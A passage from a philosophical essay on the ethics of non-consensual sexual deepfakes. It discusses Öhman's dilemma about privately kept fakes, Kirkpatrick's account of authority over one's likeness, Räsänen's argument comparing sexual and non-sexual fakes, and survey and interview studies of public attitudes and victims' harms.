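This makes Manny's complaint too much like the crew's. The footage would look different if his body were different, but the director of photography's appearance doesn't affect it. By Benn's reasoning, the footage is still of Manny even with his head removed, just as a photograph of a woman from the neck down is still a photograph of her. The footage's accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, because the actor in Kirkpatrick's body-double example had also really done what the fake showed him doing.

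Manny agreed to the original film, but probably not to this use of it. He might not mind, especially if he can no longer be recognized, and he could sell permission for it. Or he might mind a great deal, perhaps because Franny has made his body part of an attack on Daniel. Rini and Cohen quote a retired performer, Alia James, who told a journalist that face-swaps showed "a complete lack of respect for the porn performers in the movie", as well as for the actresses.

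Rini and Cohen use a journalist's word, "frankenporn", for videos in which the figure combines parts of two women. They argue that such a figure can't have a definite will of its own and that, like a fictional character, it wants whatever its creator decides. The paper's abstract describes such figures as "incapable of giving consent to their depiction".

When a video combines one woman's face with another's torso, the missing consent is that of the two women. The composite figure can't consent either, but that can't be what is wrong with the video. A cartoon character can't consent to anything, and nobody wrongs it by drawing it. In an ordinary film, an actress and a body double may agree to a scene that combines the face of one with the body of the other, and neither can complain that the resulting figure never consented. Rini and Cohen are more convincing about the makers of the video,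 who choose a face from one woman and a torso from another as though the parts were interchangeable.

### Whether the depicted person's consent is enough

A woman who asks a friend to put her face on a performer's body consents only for herself, so the friend still needs the performer's permission. The same applies when an image shows two real people together. A man who makes a synthetic image of himself in bed with his former girlfriend can consent to his own appearance in it but not to hers.

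Fewer people need to consent when the software invents the body. If a woman makes a synthetic nude of herself from her own photo, there is no performer whose consent is needed, and the people in the training data have no claim based on being depicted, so her consent is enough to ensure that the image wrongs nobody by depicting them.

Consent may not make the image permissible in every respect. Benn acknowledges that it wouldn't answer people who think pornography harms women as a group or makes inequality sexually attractive, and Story and Jenkins leave room for the view that all deepfake pornography is bad. Even if the graduate permitted a picture of herself, these critics would still object to it, as they might to a similar picture of a woman who doesn't exist.

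## Images kept private, sexual fantasy and authority over one's likeness

If Benn is right that making a synthetic intimate image wrongs the depicted person whatever happens to the image afterwards, it wrongs her even if the maker keeps it to himself and she never hears of it. Most people would probably agree. They would probably also see nothing wrong with an ordinary sexual fantasy about a real person, though nobody asks permission for that either.

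### Öhman's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case in which these two judgments conflict. A woman, A, uploads pictures and videos of herself to the internet, and B uses software to turn them into a pornographic video of her. The technology guarantees that A can never find out about the video and that B can't distribute it. Kirkpatrick, who uses the case to develop his own theory, adds that nobody else can ever learn that the video exists.

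These conditions remove the usual objections. The video can't humiliate A or cost her a job, and B can't blackmail her with it. Öhman thinks most people will still feel that B is doing something wrong. But it is hard to say how making this sealed video differs from vividly imagining the same scene, so Öhman has three claims that can't all be true:

1. It is wrong for B to make the sealed video.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone.
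3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman calls this the "pervert's dilemma", after the philosopher Morgan Luck's "gamer's dilemma" about virtual murder and virtual child abuse. Danaher (2020), in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies*, dislikes the name because the puzzle arises only for fantasies we don't consider perverted. Danaher grants that a fantasy about rape or about a child may be morally troubling, and sets such cases aside.

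One way out of the dilemma is to condemn ordinary sexual fantasies, but that would condemn a large part of most people's mental lives. Another is to accept that B does nothing wrong, but then a stranger may make nude pictures from a woman's graduation photo as long as he keeps them private. Öhman instead looks for a difference between the video and the fantasy.

Vividness doesn't seem to distinguish a private synthetic image from a sexual fantasy, since some people can picture things far more clearly than others and nobody thinks they need more permission to fantasize. Pointing out that B treats A as a sexual object doesn't help much either, since he might do the same in his imagination. Kirkpatrick also varies the case so that a lottery program picks A's photos from a large collection, and B never knows whom the video shows. Someone could still say that B endorses A's sexualization by making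 the video. Kirkpatrick replies that objectifying someone may wrong her, but is hard to call a harm when it makes no difference to how her life goes.

### The appeal to gender inequality

Öhman's own solution uses levels of abstraction, an idea the philosopher Luciano Floridi adapted from computer science. A level of abstraction is, roughly, the set of features that a description takes into account. We can describe two people as human beings or as a mother and her son, and only the second description shows that they have special duties to each other. The choice of level can also affect whether an act looks harmful. A racist insult that a man shrugs off does little damage as an exchange between two individuals, but it may still help to oppress his ethnic group.

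The sealed video looks much like a fantasy when it is described as something B does with a file about A. Öhman thinks this description leaves out what matters most, the part such videos play in the oppression of women. Male producers and consumers, the technology and misogyny together make the videos possible. The practice as a whole helps reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video can be said to cause this. Sexual fantasy isn't part of that system in the same way. Inequality may shape what particular people fantasize about, but having fantasies is a normal part of human life.

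Öhman accepts that, on this view, the verdict depends on what a practice means in a particular society. He considers a man who draws crude sexual pictures of women he has met, and says that, as far as he knows, this isn't a common practice in gender oppression today, although it could become one.

Danaher thinks Öhman's argument is too hasty. He sees it as a version of the radical feminist critique of all pornography, which holds that even material that harms nobody involved in making it contributes to women's oppression. If a patriarchal ideology makes the video objectionable, the same ideology might explain why the man draws his pictures. It might also explain many fantasies, which would bring the dilemma back.

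Danaher also doubts that pornography has a fixed social meaning, since some feminist producers are trying to change it. Whether synthetic videos contribute to oppression depends largely on how people share them and use them as weapons. Nobody can share B's video or use it as a weapon, so it can't frighten other women or teach other men anything. This makes it an odd example of a practice that contributes to oppression in those ways.

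Benn is sympathetic to arguments about women as a group, but she points out that they don't explain how an image wrongs the person in it. If Öhman's account were complete, any other woman would have as good a complaint as the woman in the image.

### A rich man in the video

Kirkpatrick asks what we would think if the person in the sealed video were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. He suspects that most people would say B wrongs this man just as he would wrong an actress. If so, gender oppression can't be the only thing wrong with making the video. Kirkpatrick accepts that gender oppression explains why many of these images are so serious and what they do in society.

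Öhman gives a partial reply by comparing a famous actress with a male politician. He says that both have an interest in B not making the film, but that these interests "differ in legitimacy" because of the wider inequality. That seems reasonable, but it concedes that the politician has some legitimate interest, and we can't identify that interest by appealing to gender oppression. Öhman could instead deny that B wrongs the politician at all when the video is sealed. Few people can have firm convictions about videos of rich men that no one will ever discover, so this position is less strange than it may sound.

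In a 2026 defence of the structural view, Mahr gives reasons not to start from individual cases at all, though without discussing the sealed video. Mahr argues that lawyers who treat each image as one person's violation of another's rights tend to overlook the platforms that amplify and profit from such images. These lawyers also have trouble explaining why the targets are so often women, especially women in politics and journalism. Mahr thinks the usual explanations, such as how visible a woman is or how many pictures of her are available, leave out the social habit of treating women's bodies as open to sexual use.

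Mahr calls what the makers do "visual coercion", meaning that they use images to force a scenario onto someone's identity. Often they are showing that they can make a woman appear however they like, rather than trying to convince anyone that she really did what the picture shows. Mahr connects this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic violence, domination through images and meanings without physical force, and with much older practices such as medieval shame paintings. Some feminist scholars Mahr reviews add that the threat of such images restricts women's participation online, which would affect even women who haven't been targeted yet.

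This argument is persuasive about the images people actually make and share, but much of it depends on the images having an audience. Mahr locates the harm in "imposing sexualized visibility" on people without their consent, and the sealed video makes A visible only to B. A defender of the structural view could reply that B still supports the system by using software that exists to meet the demand from men like him. But then B, like someone who buys shirts from a company that mistreats its workers, may be doing something wrong without wronging A in particular.

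Mahr's words "without their consent" also matter, because a picture that a woman asked for wouldn't coerce her, even in a very unequal society. So the structural view seems to rely on individuals having some claim over images of themselves. Mahr's own proposals include registers in which people could protect their likenesses against synthetic use.

### Accepting private images

Story and Jenkins argue that a man who keeps a fake to himself, as B does, isn't trying to tamper with anyone's social identity. They therefore conclude that it is "not obvious" that he "does anything inherently wrong". Kirkpatrick quotes this conclusion and disagrees with it.

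Story and Jenkins find private images worrying, though not inherently wrong. If a man makes a sexual video of a colleague and watches it every night, he may start to treat her differently at work, and that is a reason not to make it. They say the same about fantasies, which can also affect how someone behaves. They therefore see the image and the fantasy as morally rather alike, since either may turn out badly for the person it is about without being wrong in itself.

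The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023), a blog post from Toronto Metropolitan University, goes further and proposes treating this material as sexual fantasy in order to "destigmatize" it. According to the post, relying only on the idea of gender-based violence can marginalize people with unusual sexual tastes, expose racialized and marginalized men to more surveillance and prosecution, and keep expanding the criminal law. Anyone drafting an offence should take those risks seriously. But they are mostly reasons to be careful about punishment, and B could wrong A even if the police should leave him alone. Calling the video a fantasy also doesn't answer Öhman's question, which is whether it matters that B has turned his fantasy into a video of a real woman.

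Koplin and Bhatia, who deny that fake nudes violate privacy, still refuse to call private creation "morally benign". The makers also seem to find images different from fantasies. Rini and Cohen observe that the users who commissioned videos on the early forums, sometimes of former girlfriends or acquaintances, seemed to need to "externalize a fantasy" about a specific woman. Men who were satisfied with imagining these women would have had little reason to commission a video. But a man with a poor visual imagination might make a private image without the wish for power that Rini and Cohen see in those users. Their motives therefore don't establish a general difference between images and fantasies.

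### Bare wrongs and authority

Kirkpatrick thinks that B wrongs A, that ordinary fantasies are permissible, and that we can explain the difference without mentioning gender. His explanation relies on bare wrongs, acts that wrong someone without damaging any of their interests apart from the right itself. For example, someone who walks through another person's house without permission wrongs the owner even if they leave everything as it was. Someone who promises never to photograph a friend and then secretly does so also wrongs the friend, even if nobody ever finds out.

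Kirkpatrick takes his account of such cases from the philosopher David Owens, who distinguishes two kinds of interest. A non-normative interest is one that people have whether or not anyone has a duty to respect it. Being liked is good for people, for example, but others don't necessarily wrong them by disliking them. A normative interest concerns rights and duties themselves. People have an interest in being able to decide, by giving or refusing consent, whether what somebody does to them counts as a wrong. Owens calls this kind of interest an authority interest, and thinks such authority is worth having for its own sake.

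A homeowner, for instance, wants her carpets kept clean, but she also wants to decide who comes in. A trespasser who wipes his feet leaves the carpets clean but takes that decision away from her. Someone who secretly photographs a friend after promising not to does much the same, because the friend had used the promise to make photographs of himself off limits.

Kirkpatrick argues that people have an authority interest in their own image, which includes deciding whether, where and how others may use it. From this he derives a narrower right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of a person's face, voice or other identifying features as raw material for generating new performances without that person's permission.

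The right protects what Kirkpatrick calls authorship, our interest in being the only source of the actions and performances that carry our identity. We deal with other people through our faces and voices, so a video that makes someone appear to act breaks the link between her and what she seems to do. She has this interest even if she cares little about her public image. De Ruiter also starts from the importance of the face, but she is mostly concerned with how others come to know us, whereas Kirkpatrick's right applies even if nobody else sees the video.

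American law already gives people some control of this sort through the right of publicity. In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with a "human cannonball" performer against a broadcaster that had filmed and televised his act without his permission. But courts usually apply the right to commercial uses and justify it in economic terms, so it would give little help to a graduate whose face has no market value. Kirkpatrick thinks the graduate has authority over her face even so.

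If Kirkpatrick is right, authority over one's likeness may be the more general claim that explains why real intimate recordings require separate permissions. He applies the same authority to leaked nudes and to photographs taken up women's skirts. A woman can also use this authority to permit a synthetic image, and then the maker doesn't wrong her, even if the image later harms her. He mentions people who have lost their voices to degenerative illness and have software recreate them, and film actors who agree to look younger on screen. In his account, the distress or lost work that an unauthorized image causes is a further wrong that follows from the original one.

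### The forged cheque

Kirkpatrick illustrates the idea with a debt. A owes B £50 and means to pay. Before she can write a cheque, B steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. He has taken no more than she owed him, but he has wronged her, because authorizing the payment was up to her. Kirkpatrick thinks B would have wronged her even if a fatal accident had stopped him from cashing the cheque.

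Kirkpatrick applies this explanation to a case in which someone re-enacts a pornographic actor's released scene using a body double and the actor's face. The video accurately shows something the actor did, just as the cheque stated the right sum. But the actor never gave this performance, so the maker has, in effect, forged it. Kirkpatrick thinks labelling the video as fake doesn't put things right, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

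The cheque example clearly shows that something can be accurate and still unauthorized, but it is weaker evidence that people have this kind of authority over pictures of themselves. A signature on a cheque counts as the account holder's act because of rules that banks and their customers follow. There are also rules about property and promises, which determine what the trespasser and the secret photographer weren't allowed to do. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the sealed video will say that no such rule covers it.

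A forged cheque is also meant to be used in A's name, even if an accident prevents it. The sealed video can't be used that way, because nobody but B can ever see it. B's behaviour might be more like practising A's signature at home and then burning the paper. Many people would find that creepy but might hesitate to say that it wrongs her.

### Depiction and simulation

Giving people authority over their own image could easily forbid too much, and Kirkpatrick tests his view on four uses that seem permissible even though no one has asked the person pictured for permission. Someone shows a hairdresser a photo of a stranger to get the same haircut. A hobbyist paints a realistic oil portrait of a celebrity from a public photograph. An animator draws a crude caricature of a politician in embarrassing scenes that never took place. Someone looks at a yearbook photo to stimulate a private sexual fantasy.

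Kirkpatrick classes the haircut, the portrait and the caricature as depiction. In each, someone interprets another person's appearance through their own skill and perception, and the result isn't presented as something the subject did. He classes a deepfake as simulation because software processes data from the subject's face to generate a performance by her. He says people have no authority to stop others from interpreting their public appearance but may stop others from simulating their presence.

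Kirkpatrick answers Öhman's dilemma by distinguishing B's video from a private fantasy about a yearbook photo. He argues that the interest in authority over one's likeness concerns dealings between people, which shared rules can regulate, and that a private thought isn't a "use" of the photo in that sense. The person looking at the yearbook doesn't alter the photo or produce anything from it. B manipulated A's features to make a video, which is a lasting object outside his mind even if he keeps it well hidden.

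The four verdicts are easy to accept, but the haircut, the portrait and the caricature aren't realistic sexual images, so they don't show whether they are permissible because of the maker's skill. Suppose a painter works from the graduation photo for six months, produces a nude of the graduate that looks exactly like a photograph, and locks it in a cupboard. He made every brushstroke by eye and by hand, so the painting seems to be a depiction. A stranger then uses software to produce an identical picture in a minute. If the graduate found both, it would be strange for her to object only to the stranger's, since the painter has, if anything, given her more unwanted attention.

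Kirkpatrick could say that a painting this realistic does present itself as a record of something she did. He writes that a deepfake removes the visible distance between the artist's canvas and the subject's body, and this painting removes it too. But he insists that the wrong has nothing to do with whether a viewer might be fooled, so he can't easily rest the case on the painting's realism. Or he could accept that the painter commits no bare wrong, and find another explanation for what is disturbing about the cupboard.

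Manual photo editing is even harder to classify. A man might cut the graduate's face out of her photo with an ordinary editing program, place it on a nude body and spend an evening matching the skin tones. This resembles a depiction because he does the work himself, without an algorithm trained on her face. But he uses her face as material instead of interpreting it, which is what Kirkpatrick objects to in a simulation.

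The use of her face seems to matter more than the evening the editor spent on the picture, because skill with the program doesn't make the face any less hers. Benn's history of hand retouching supports this. Kirkpatrick could agree without changing his view much, since he already extends authority over one's image to abuses that involve no AI. He would then have to admit that the right isn't specifically a right against algorithms, which are only the easiest way to violate it.

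His distinction also covers some innocent uses of software. The harmless *Spider-Man* clip uses Jim Carrey's features to generate a performance he never gave, so by Kirkpatrick's test it wrongs him unless he agreed to it. By the same test, a satirist wrongs a politician by animating the politician's real face, but not by making the same joke in a hand-drawn cartoon. Kirkpatrick could reply that these are tiny wrongs, like stepping on a neighbour's lawn, and he claims only that the violation of authority is part of what makes deepfakes wrong. But then something else has to explain why a fake nude of the graduate is so much worse than the Carrey clip. The obvious explanation is that the nude is sexual, but sexual content plays no part in the right as he defines it.

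### Where intuitions run out

Kirkpatrick knows that some readers won't share his starting point. Other philosophers have discussed the rape of an unconscious person who suffers no injury and never learns of it. Almost everyone agrees that this is a grave wrong, so the case is good evidence that wrongs don't require harm. There is no such agreement about private synthetic images, which some people see as a form of sexual fantasy aided by technology.

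To persuade people who doubt that private images are wrong, Kirkpatrick argues that B treats A's identity as his own to rearrange, uses her for his own gratification and denies her the authority to refuse. But someone who doubts that A has this authority will also doubt that B denies it to her. Kirkpatrick acknowledges "a genuine intuition stalemate" and limits his aim to explaining what is at stake for people who already think private images are wrong.

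Danaher takes an intermediate position. He thinks it is impermissible to make actual deepfake pornography of people without their consent, but he isn't sure what he would think of a video that could never get out, and suspects it would trouble him less. His uncertainty raises a doubt about Öhman's case. People who condemn the sealed video may be reacting to the thought of an ordinary video on a laptop, which could get out.

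The fact that the sealed video harms nobody isn't enough to show that B does nothing wrong, though, because the same argument would excuse the careful trespasser and the friend who secretly broke his promise. Anyone who thinks those two do wrong but B doesn't has to explain why people should have this kind of authority over their houses and not over their faces. Perhaps people can't live comfortably in houses unless someone owns them, while people have always had to put up with others looking at their faces, remembering them and imagining things about them. That explanation is reasonable, but it needs an argument too.

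### Files and fantasies

In practice, nobody can guarantee that a video stays private in the way Öhman describes. Danaher points out that someone who turns a fantasy into a deepfake creates a file they can easily share or use to humiliate the person in it. He doesn't know of any deepfakes that can't be shared, and thinks that debating imaginary ones has little practical use. Story and Jenkins accept that a man could in theory make and watch his videos on a computer with no network connection in a bunker on an island, but they think this must be extremely rare. They add that the apps people use probably have a share button.

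An intimate image can reach other people even if the man who has it sincerely intends to keep it private. He may lose his phone, quarrel with the woman in the picture and change his mind, or die and leave his laptop to his sister. A fantasy doesn't spread in these ways. He could describe it to his friends, but they would have only his word for what he had imagined and no image to forward to her employer.

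This difference between private images and fantasies doesn't depend on any theory of authority. The maker exposes the depicted person to a risk of serious harm for his own pleasure and without her consent. Similarly, a drunk driver wrongs the people he passes even if he gets home without hitting anyone. Legislators can use the same reasoning to justify making creation an offence, whatever they think of Öhman's dilemma.

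The reply has limits, however. Because the risk depends on how careful the maker is, the reply implies that a man who encrypts his files does less wrong than one who leaves them on a shared computer, and that a man who deletes the image after a minute does less wrong still. The reply also applies to the painting in the cupboard, since a burglar could find it.

More importantly, the risk of a leak may not explain what the depicted person minds. Suppose a woman learns that a colleague made a nude image of her, looked at it once and destroyed it before anyone else could see it. She no longer has any reason to worry about a leak. If she still thinks he should have asked her first, she must be objecting to his making the image, and the risk of a leak can't fully explain her complaint.

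## Why sexual content changes the judgment: the argument and the surveys

Suppose the colleague had instead made a fake video of the woman playing the piano, watched it once and destroyed it. He would still have lacked her permission, but most people would think it much less serious than the nude, if they minded at all. The right Kirkpatrick describes, against the use of one's features to generate new performances, covers both cases, so something about the sexual content must explain why people judge them differently.

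### An apple and a sex video

In *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, Räsänen (2026) argues that this difference should trouble anyone whose sexual ethics relies on consent. His example is Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, who went to court over fake sexual videos of herself. If the videos had shown her eating an apple or reading a novel, few people would have thought it nearly as bad to make them, though she wouldn't have consented to that either.

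Räsänen also makes the point with a bare-difference argument, a method the philosopher James Rachels used in an article on euthanasia. It compares two cases that differ in only one respect. If we judge them differently, that difference must matter morally. In Räsänen's example, Alex makes a sexual deepfake of Bella and shares it online, while Charlie makes and shares a non-sexual deepfake of Diane. Alex seems to do something worse, but neither woman consented, so the lack of consent can't by itself explain why.

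Many people would say that sex is special because it is private and intimate, or because it ought to express love. Räsänen thinks OnlyFans, a subscription site where people sell pictures and videos of themselves, many of them sexual, poses a problem for this view. Someone who sells sex videos there makes sex public for money, so she seems to violate whatever makes sex special. Her defenders often reply that sex isn't a big deal and can be work like any other. But if that is true, it is hard to see why a fake sex video should be much worse than a fake video of someone eating an apple.

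Räsänen claims that people can't consistently accept online sex work while condemning sexual fakes as worse than other fakes. He says he isn't arguing against online sex work or defending deepfakes.

### Benatar's two views of sex

Räsänen adapts the puzzle from *Two Views of Sexual Ethics*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher David Benatar. On what Benatar calls the significance view, sex is permissible only when it expresses romantic love. On the casual view, sex is a pleasure like any other, such as eating good food, and people may pursue it subject to the rules that apply to everything else.

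The casual view allows casual sex and condemns rape as an interference with someone's freedom. But Benatar argues that it can't explain why rape is worse than forcing someone to eat a tomato. He thinks it also can't easily explain why children can't consent to sex, since parents may make many other decisions for them, such as taking them to the opera. The significance view can explain why rape and sex with children are grave wrongs, but it also condemns casual sex.

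Some philosophers accept that result. Primoratz (2001), in *Sexual Morality*, quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "There is no such thing as a casual, non-significant sexual act". He finds three main conceptions of sex on which consent isn't enough. One confines sex to marriage and procreation, another ties it to love, and the third is radical feminist. Räsänen's puzzle is aimed at people who think that consenting adults may do as they like, so it isn't a problem for someone who already disapproves of OnlyFans on such grounds.

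The blog post *On Benatar's Two Views of Sexual Ethics* (Danaher, 2013) argues that Benatar confuses having many partners with treating sex as meaningless, since a person could have many partners and care about each of them. Danaher suggests, without quite endorsing, an intermediate view on which sex requires some emotional bond but not a deep or lasting one. This view may allow casual sex, but it offers less support for OnlyFans, because a performer is unlikely to have even a modest bond with thousands of subscribers.

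### Harm and reputation

Greater harm could be a large part of why sexual fakes are worse, but it isn't the whole explanation. Räsänen points to the unconscious rape victim, who is wronged even if she isn't harmed. He adds that nobody knows how much of the harm from sexual fakes comes from the fake itself and how much from the taboo around sex. Still, Bella will probably suffer more than Diane, and Alex can foresee that harm, which counts even if it depends on a taboo.

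Räsänen takes damage to reputation more seriously. A deepfake of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti did his reputation no obvious damage, and few people thought it seriously wrong. A sexual fake could easily damage Meloni's reputation. But if there is nothing shameful about having sex on camera, people are mistaken to think less of her for it. Räsänen compares this to a deeply racist society where people despise anyone who talks to a person of another race. If somebody there made a fake video of a man having such a conversation, one could say that the wrong lies in the society's racism, and that there is nothing especially bad about making the video.

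That would let the maker off too lightly. If the maker knows what the neighbours will do to the man when they see the video, he is using their racism to hurt the man, and a video of a different conversation would have been less wrong. Räsänen grants that someone might say this. But, like Benn on defamation, he expects most people to think a sexual fake would still be wrong if it damaged no one's reputation.

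A reviewer of Räsänen's paper raised the example of a fake video of someone giving a Nazi salute, which would also ruin a reputation. Räsänen answers that making this video is wrong because it is wrong to be a Nazi, whereas it isn't wrong to have sex on camera. This is his least convincing reply, because actors play Nazis without doing anything wrong, so an act can be wrong even when depicting it isn't. The maker of the salute video wrongs the person in it by attributing the salute to them. Attributing an act that isn't shameful at all may still wrong someone to a comparable degree.

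Räsänen also considers whether sexual fakes are especially wrong only for people who believe that sex is special. Benatar had discussed a similar idea about rape, using the comparison of forcing someone to eat pork. We can recognize that it is worse to do this to a Muslim, a Jew or a vegetarian than to someone who eats pork, even if we don't share the victim's beliefs. But Räsänen points out that raping a sex worker is no less wrong than raping anyone else, and he doubts that many people would think a fake of an OnlyFans model less wrong than a fake of Meloni. He seems right about both. A model who regards sex as an ordinary job can still object that she never agreed to the fake.

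### Woollard on control

Woollard (2019), in *Promiscuity, Paedophilia, Rape, and the Significance of the Sexual*, replies to Benatar that two common mistakes make his dilemma tempting. One is to think of rape as sex with the consent missing. She quotes the philosopher Susan Brison, who points out that nobody thinks of theft as gift-giving with the consent missing. Without consent, people are no longer doing the same thing together, just as two people aren't having a conversation if one is forcing the other to speak.

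A rape victim's main loss is control over whether someone has sex with her, not an opportunity to have sex. So it is also a mistake to suppose that doing something to a person without her consent is wrong in proportion to how much she values the activity. That seems to work for tools, since taking a neighbour's car is worse than taking her lawnmower because she needs the car more. But Woollard discusses an example from Archard (2007), *The wrong of rape*, of a woman who has had sex, didn't find it especially unpleasant, and gave it up because she doesn't value it. Rape would wrong her as seriously as it would wrong anyone else.

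Woollard concludes that the value of control matters, and that rape is worse than other coercion to the extent that sexual autonomy is more important than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen calls her refutation of Benatar plausible but asks why sexual autonomy should be more important. Grabbing someone's breast is worse than grabbing her arm, though both interfere with her body, so the fact that sex involves our bodies can't be the whole explanation. He thinks that if the explanation is that sex is special, the objection to OnlyFans returns.

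Woollard anticipated this question, and her answer, which Räsänen doesn't discuss, is better than he allows. She thinks Benatar conflates how important sex is with what makes it good. Following the philosopher Seiriol Morgan, she describes sexual desire as a bodily appetite to which people give many different meanings, including love, admiration and humiliation. How others treat us sexually therefore has much to do with their attitudes to us as people with bodies. That is a reason to want control over that treatment, but it doesn't follow that love is the only acceptable attitude, since sex between comparative strangers can be respectful and joyful.

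She makes similar comparisons with art and thought. Artists' creative independence matters a great deal, but nobody expects them to draw only what they love. Most people would be horrified if someone else took control of their thoughts, but they don't conclude that they should think only profound thoughts.

If a writer publishes her diaries for money, someone who forges a diary in her name and sells it can't excuse himself by saying that she obviously doesn't care much about her private life. She is entitled both to publish her diaries and to complain about the forgery because she decides what to offer the public as her private life. An OnlyFans performer likewise decides which sexual pictures of herself to make and who may see them, and someone who makes a sexual fake of her takes that decision from her. Consent can therefore matter more where sex is involved, even if no one disapproves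 of what people consent to.

Woollard was writing about assault, and the maker of a fake doesn't touch anyone, so her argument covers him only if making a sexual picture of someone is a way of treating that person sexually. This is easy to believe when he sends the picture to the person's colleagues, and more disputable when he looks at it once and deletes it. Woollard also presents her account of desire as one promising option rather than a complete theory.

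Woollard accepts that food shares many features with sex, since both involve basic appetites to which people give complicated meanings. She is prepared to say that force-feeding may be as bad as rape, and that we have underestimated how bad it is. This casts some doubt on Räsänen's choice of an apple. A fake video of a devout Muslim politician eating pork could wrong him gravely, though it contains nothing sexual. The apple video may seem so trivial because eating an apple would mean very little to Meloni or anyone else.

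On this view, sex is one of several areas, perhaps along with religion and illness, where people have strong reasons to want the final say. Robert Morgan's thesis, *The Distinct Wrong of Sexual Attacks* (2019), makes the stronger claim that sexual attacks involve a wrong that non-sexual attacks don't. If the same is true of images, the pork video might be as bad as a sexual fake, but it couldn't involve that distinct wrong.

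### What the public thinks

Räsänen relies on his readers' untested reactions to Alex and Charlie, but several research groups have put similar cases to the public. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary cases) that varied in who the target was and what the maker did with the content.

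Respondents strongly condemned the practice, although few were familiar with the technology. They found fakes of intimate partners less acceptable than fakes of celebrities, and content for distribution less acceptable than content for personal use. Since the practice is non-consensual by definition, they were evidently judging by more than the lack of consent.

The result about partners counts against reputation as the main explanation, because celebrities usually have more of it to lose. Respondents may have been thinking about betrayed trust, or may have felt that famous people have to put up with more. The result about personal use matters for Öhman's dilemma but doesn't settle it, because a use rated less unacceptable may still be unacceptable, and respondents may not have had a sealed video in mind.

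*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied the victim's race and gender but kept the abuse the same. It involved 1,925 adults from the same three countries, and different groups of them saw computer-generated nude images of Black, East Asian or white women or men. Participants judged how much the victim and the perpetrator were to blame and how much harm the victim suffered, first from the creation of the image and then from its sharing.

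Participants thought that women suffered more harm than men from both. Male participants held perpetrators less responsible than female participants did, and saw less harm to victims. Americans blamed victims more than British and Australian participants did. They also thought a Black woman suffered less harm from the creation of a fake than a white or East Asian woman. Participants may have seen more harm to women partly because women really do have more to fear, as Öhman and Mahr would expect. But Eaton and colleagues describe a widespread belief that men always want sex and so can't really be victims, which could lead people to underestimate the harm to men.

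The closest test of Räsänen's comparison is a smaller and slightly older survey, *Violation of my body* (2024). Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States about imaginary deepfakes of themselves, varying the content, the maker and the purpose. Respondents strongly opposed the creation of such fakes without their consent and opposed sharing even more, especially if the fake showed a sexual act. This supports Räsänen's view that sexual content makes a difference. It also suggests that people mind non-sexual fakes more than his apple example implies, perhaps because a fake of oneself is more upsetting than a fake of a prime minister. If so, people object to the missing consent whether or not the content is sexual, and think it matters more when it is.

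Brigham and colleagues also cite an earlier study of labels, *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), in which Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Participants thought non-pornographic deepfakes were substantially less wrong if they were labelled as fictional. Labelling pornographic deepfakes made no such difference. So people seem to object to ordinary fakes largely because they deceive, whereas they object to sexual fakes even when nobody is deceived.

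Engineers have mostly treated deepfakes as a problem of deception. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited technical papers on defences against deepfakes and found that 34 never mentioned sexual images made without consent, and none presented a defence designed specifically against them. In a 2024 case, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, said that a label was "not appropriate in this instance" because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images, not solely from deception.

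People seem to be more lenient about looking. Some of Brigham and colleagues' respondents thought seeking out such content was more acceptable than making or sharing it. Rebecca Umbach's three-country survey, reported in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, also asked about viewing. Women were much more likely than men to report empathy for the depicted person and disgust toward the maker, and the researchers worried that viewing these images was becoming normal. A viewer joins in treating the woman in a way she hasn't agreed to, though he may feel that the damage was already done. People who share fakes also generally want an audience, and he is part of it.

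These attitudes extend beyond three rich English-speaking countries. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 16,000 respondents. People in every country considered the images harmful, and women were particularly likely to. The reasons may vary, though. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a study that considers gender norms, family and cultural taboos, participants' main fear was how quickly a fake could spread and pass for credible evidence. This gives some support to Räsänen's suspicion that taboos account for part of the harm, since a woman has more to fear from a false accusation if the alleged act would disgrace her family.

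### From opinions to wrongs

None of these surveys can show that sexual fakes really are worse than other fakes. Räsänen argues that popular judgments about sex are inconsistent, and he could accept every figure above without changing his argument. Benatar might add that respondents are still influenced by a view of sex they would say they had given up.

Majorities can also be prejudiced. When Americans judge that the same fake harms a Black woman less than a white woman, it is sensible to conclude that their judgment is flawed, and we can't then rely on their other answers as a guide to morality. Many of the questions aren't about morality anyway. Archard distinguishes between how much rape hurts and what makes it wrong, and participants who estimate the harm to a stranger in a picture are judging only how much it hurts.

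Surveys can still show that a philosopher is wrong about what people mind. Anyone who says that people object to sexual fakes only because of the deception has to explain why labels disclosing the fakery made so little difference to Kugler and Pace's participants.

Opinions also bear more directly on consent than on most moral questions, because consent depends on what the person concerned is willing to permit. When Brigham and colleagues asked people about fakes of themselves, they were in effect asking what those people would agree to. A maker who says he assumed the woman wouldn't mind is therefore assuming something that would be false of most people. On Dougherty's account, where the scope of consent depends on the available evidence, this counts against him. Some respondents were more relaxed than others, so he can't learn from a survey what this particular woman would say, but he can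 ask her.

### What victims describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 Australian adults, 15 of them victims of synthetic intimate images and 10 of them perpetrators. The interviews were held in June 2024 and averaged 48 minutes. Victims described anxiety, depression and shame. Several stopped posting photos or withdrew from social life, and one said she had started drinking very heavily.

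Some people had lasting anxiety just because someone might share an image. Kim, who worked with children in a small community, said that not knowing what had been shared was as bad as the image itself. A man who threatens to share a fake, or merely lets the woman know it exists, can therefore do a good deal of harm without posting anything.

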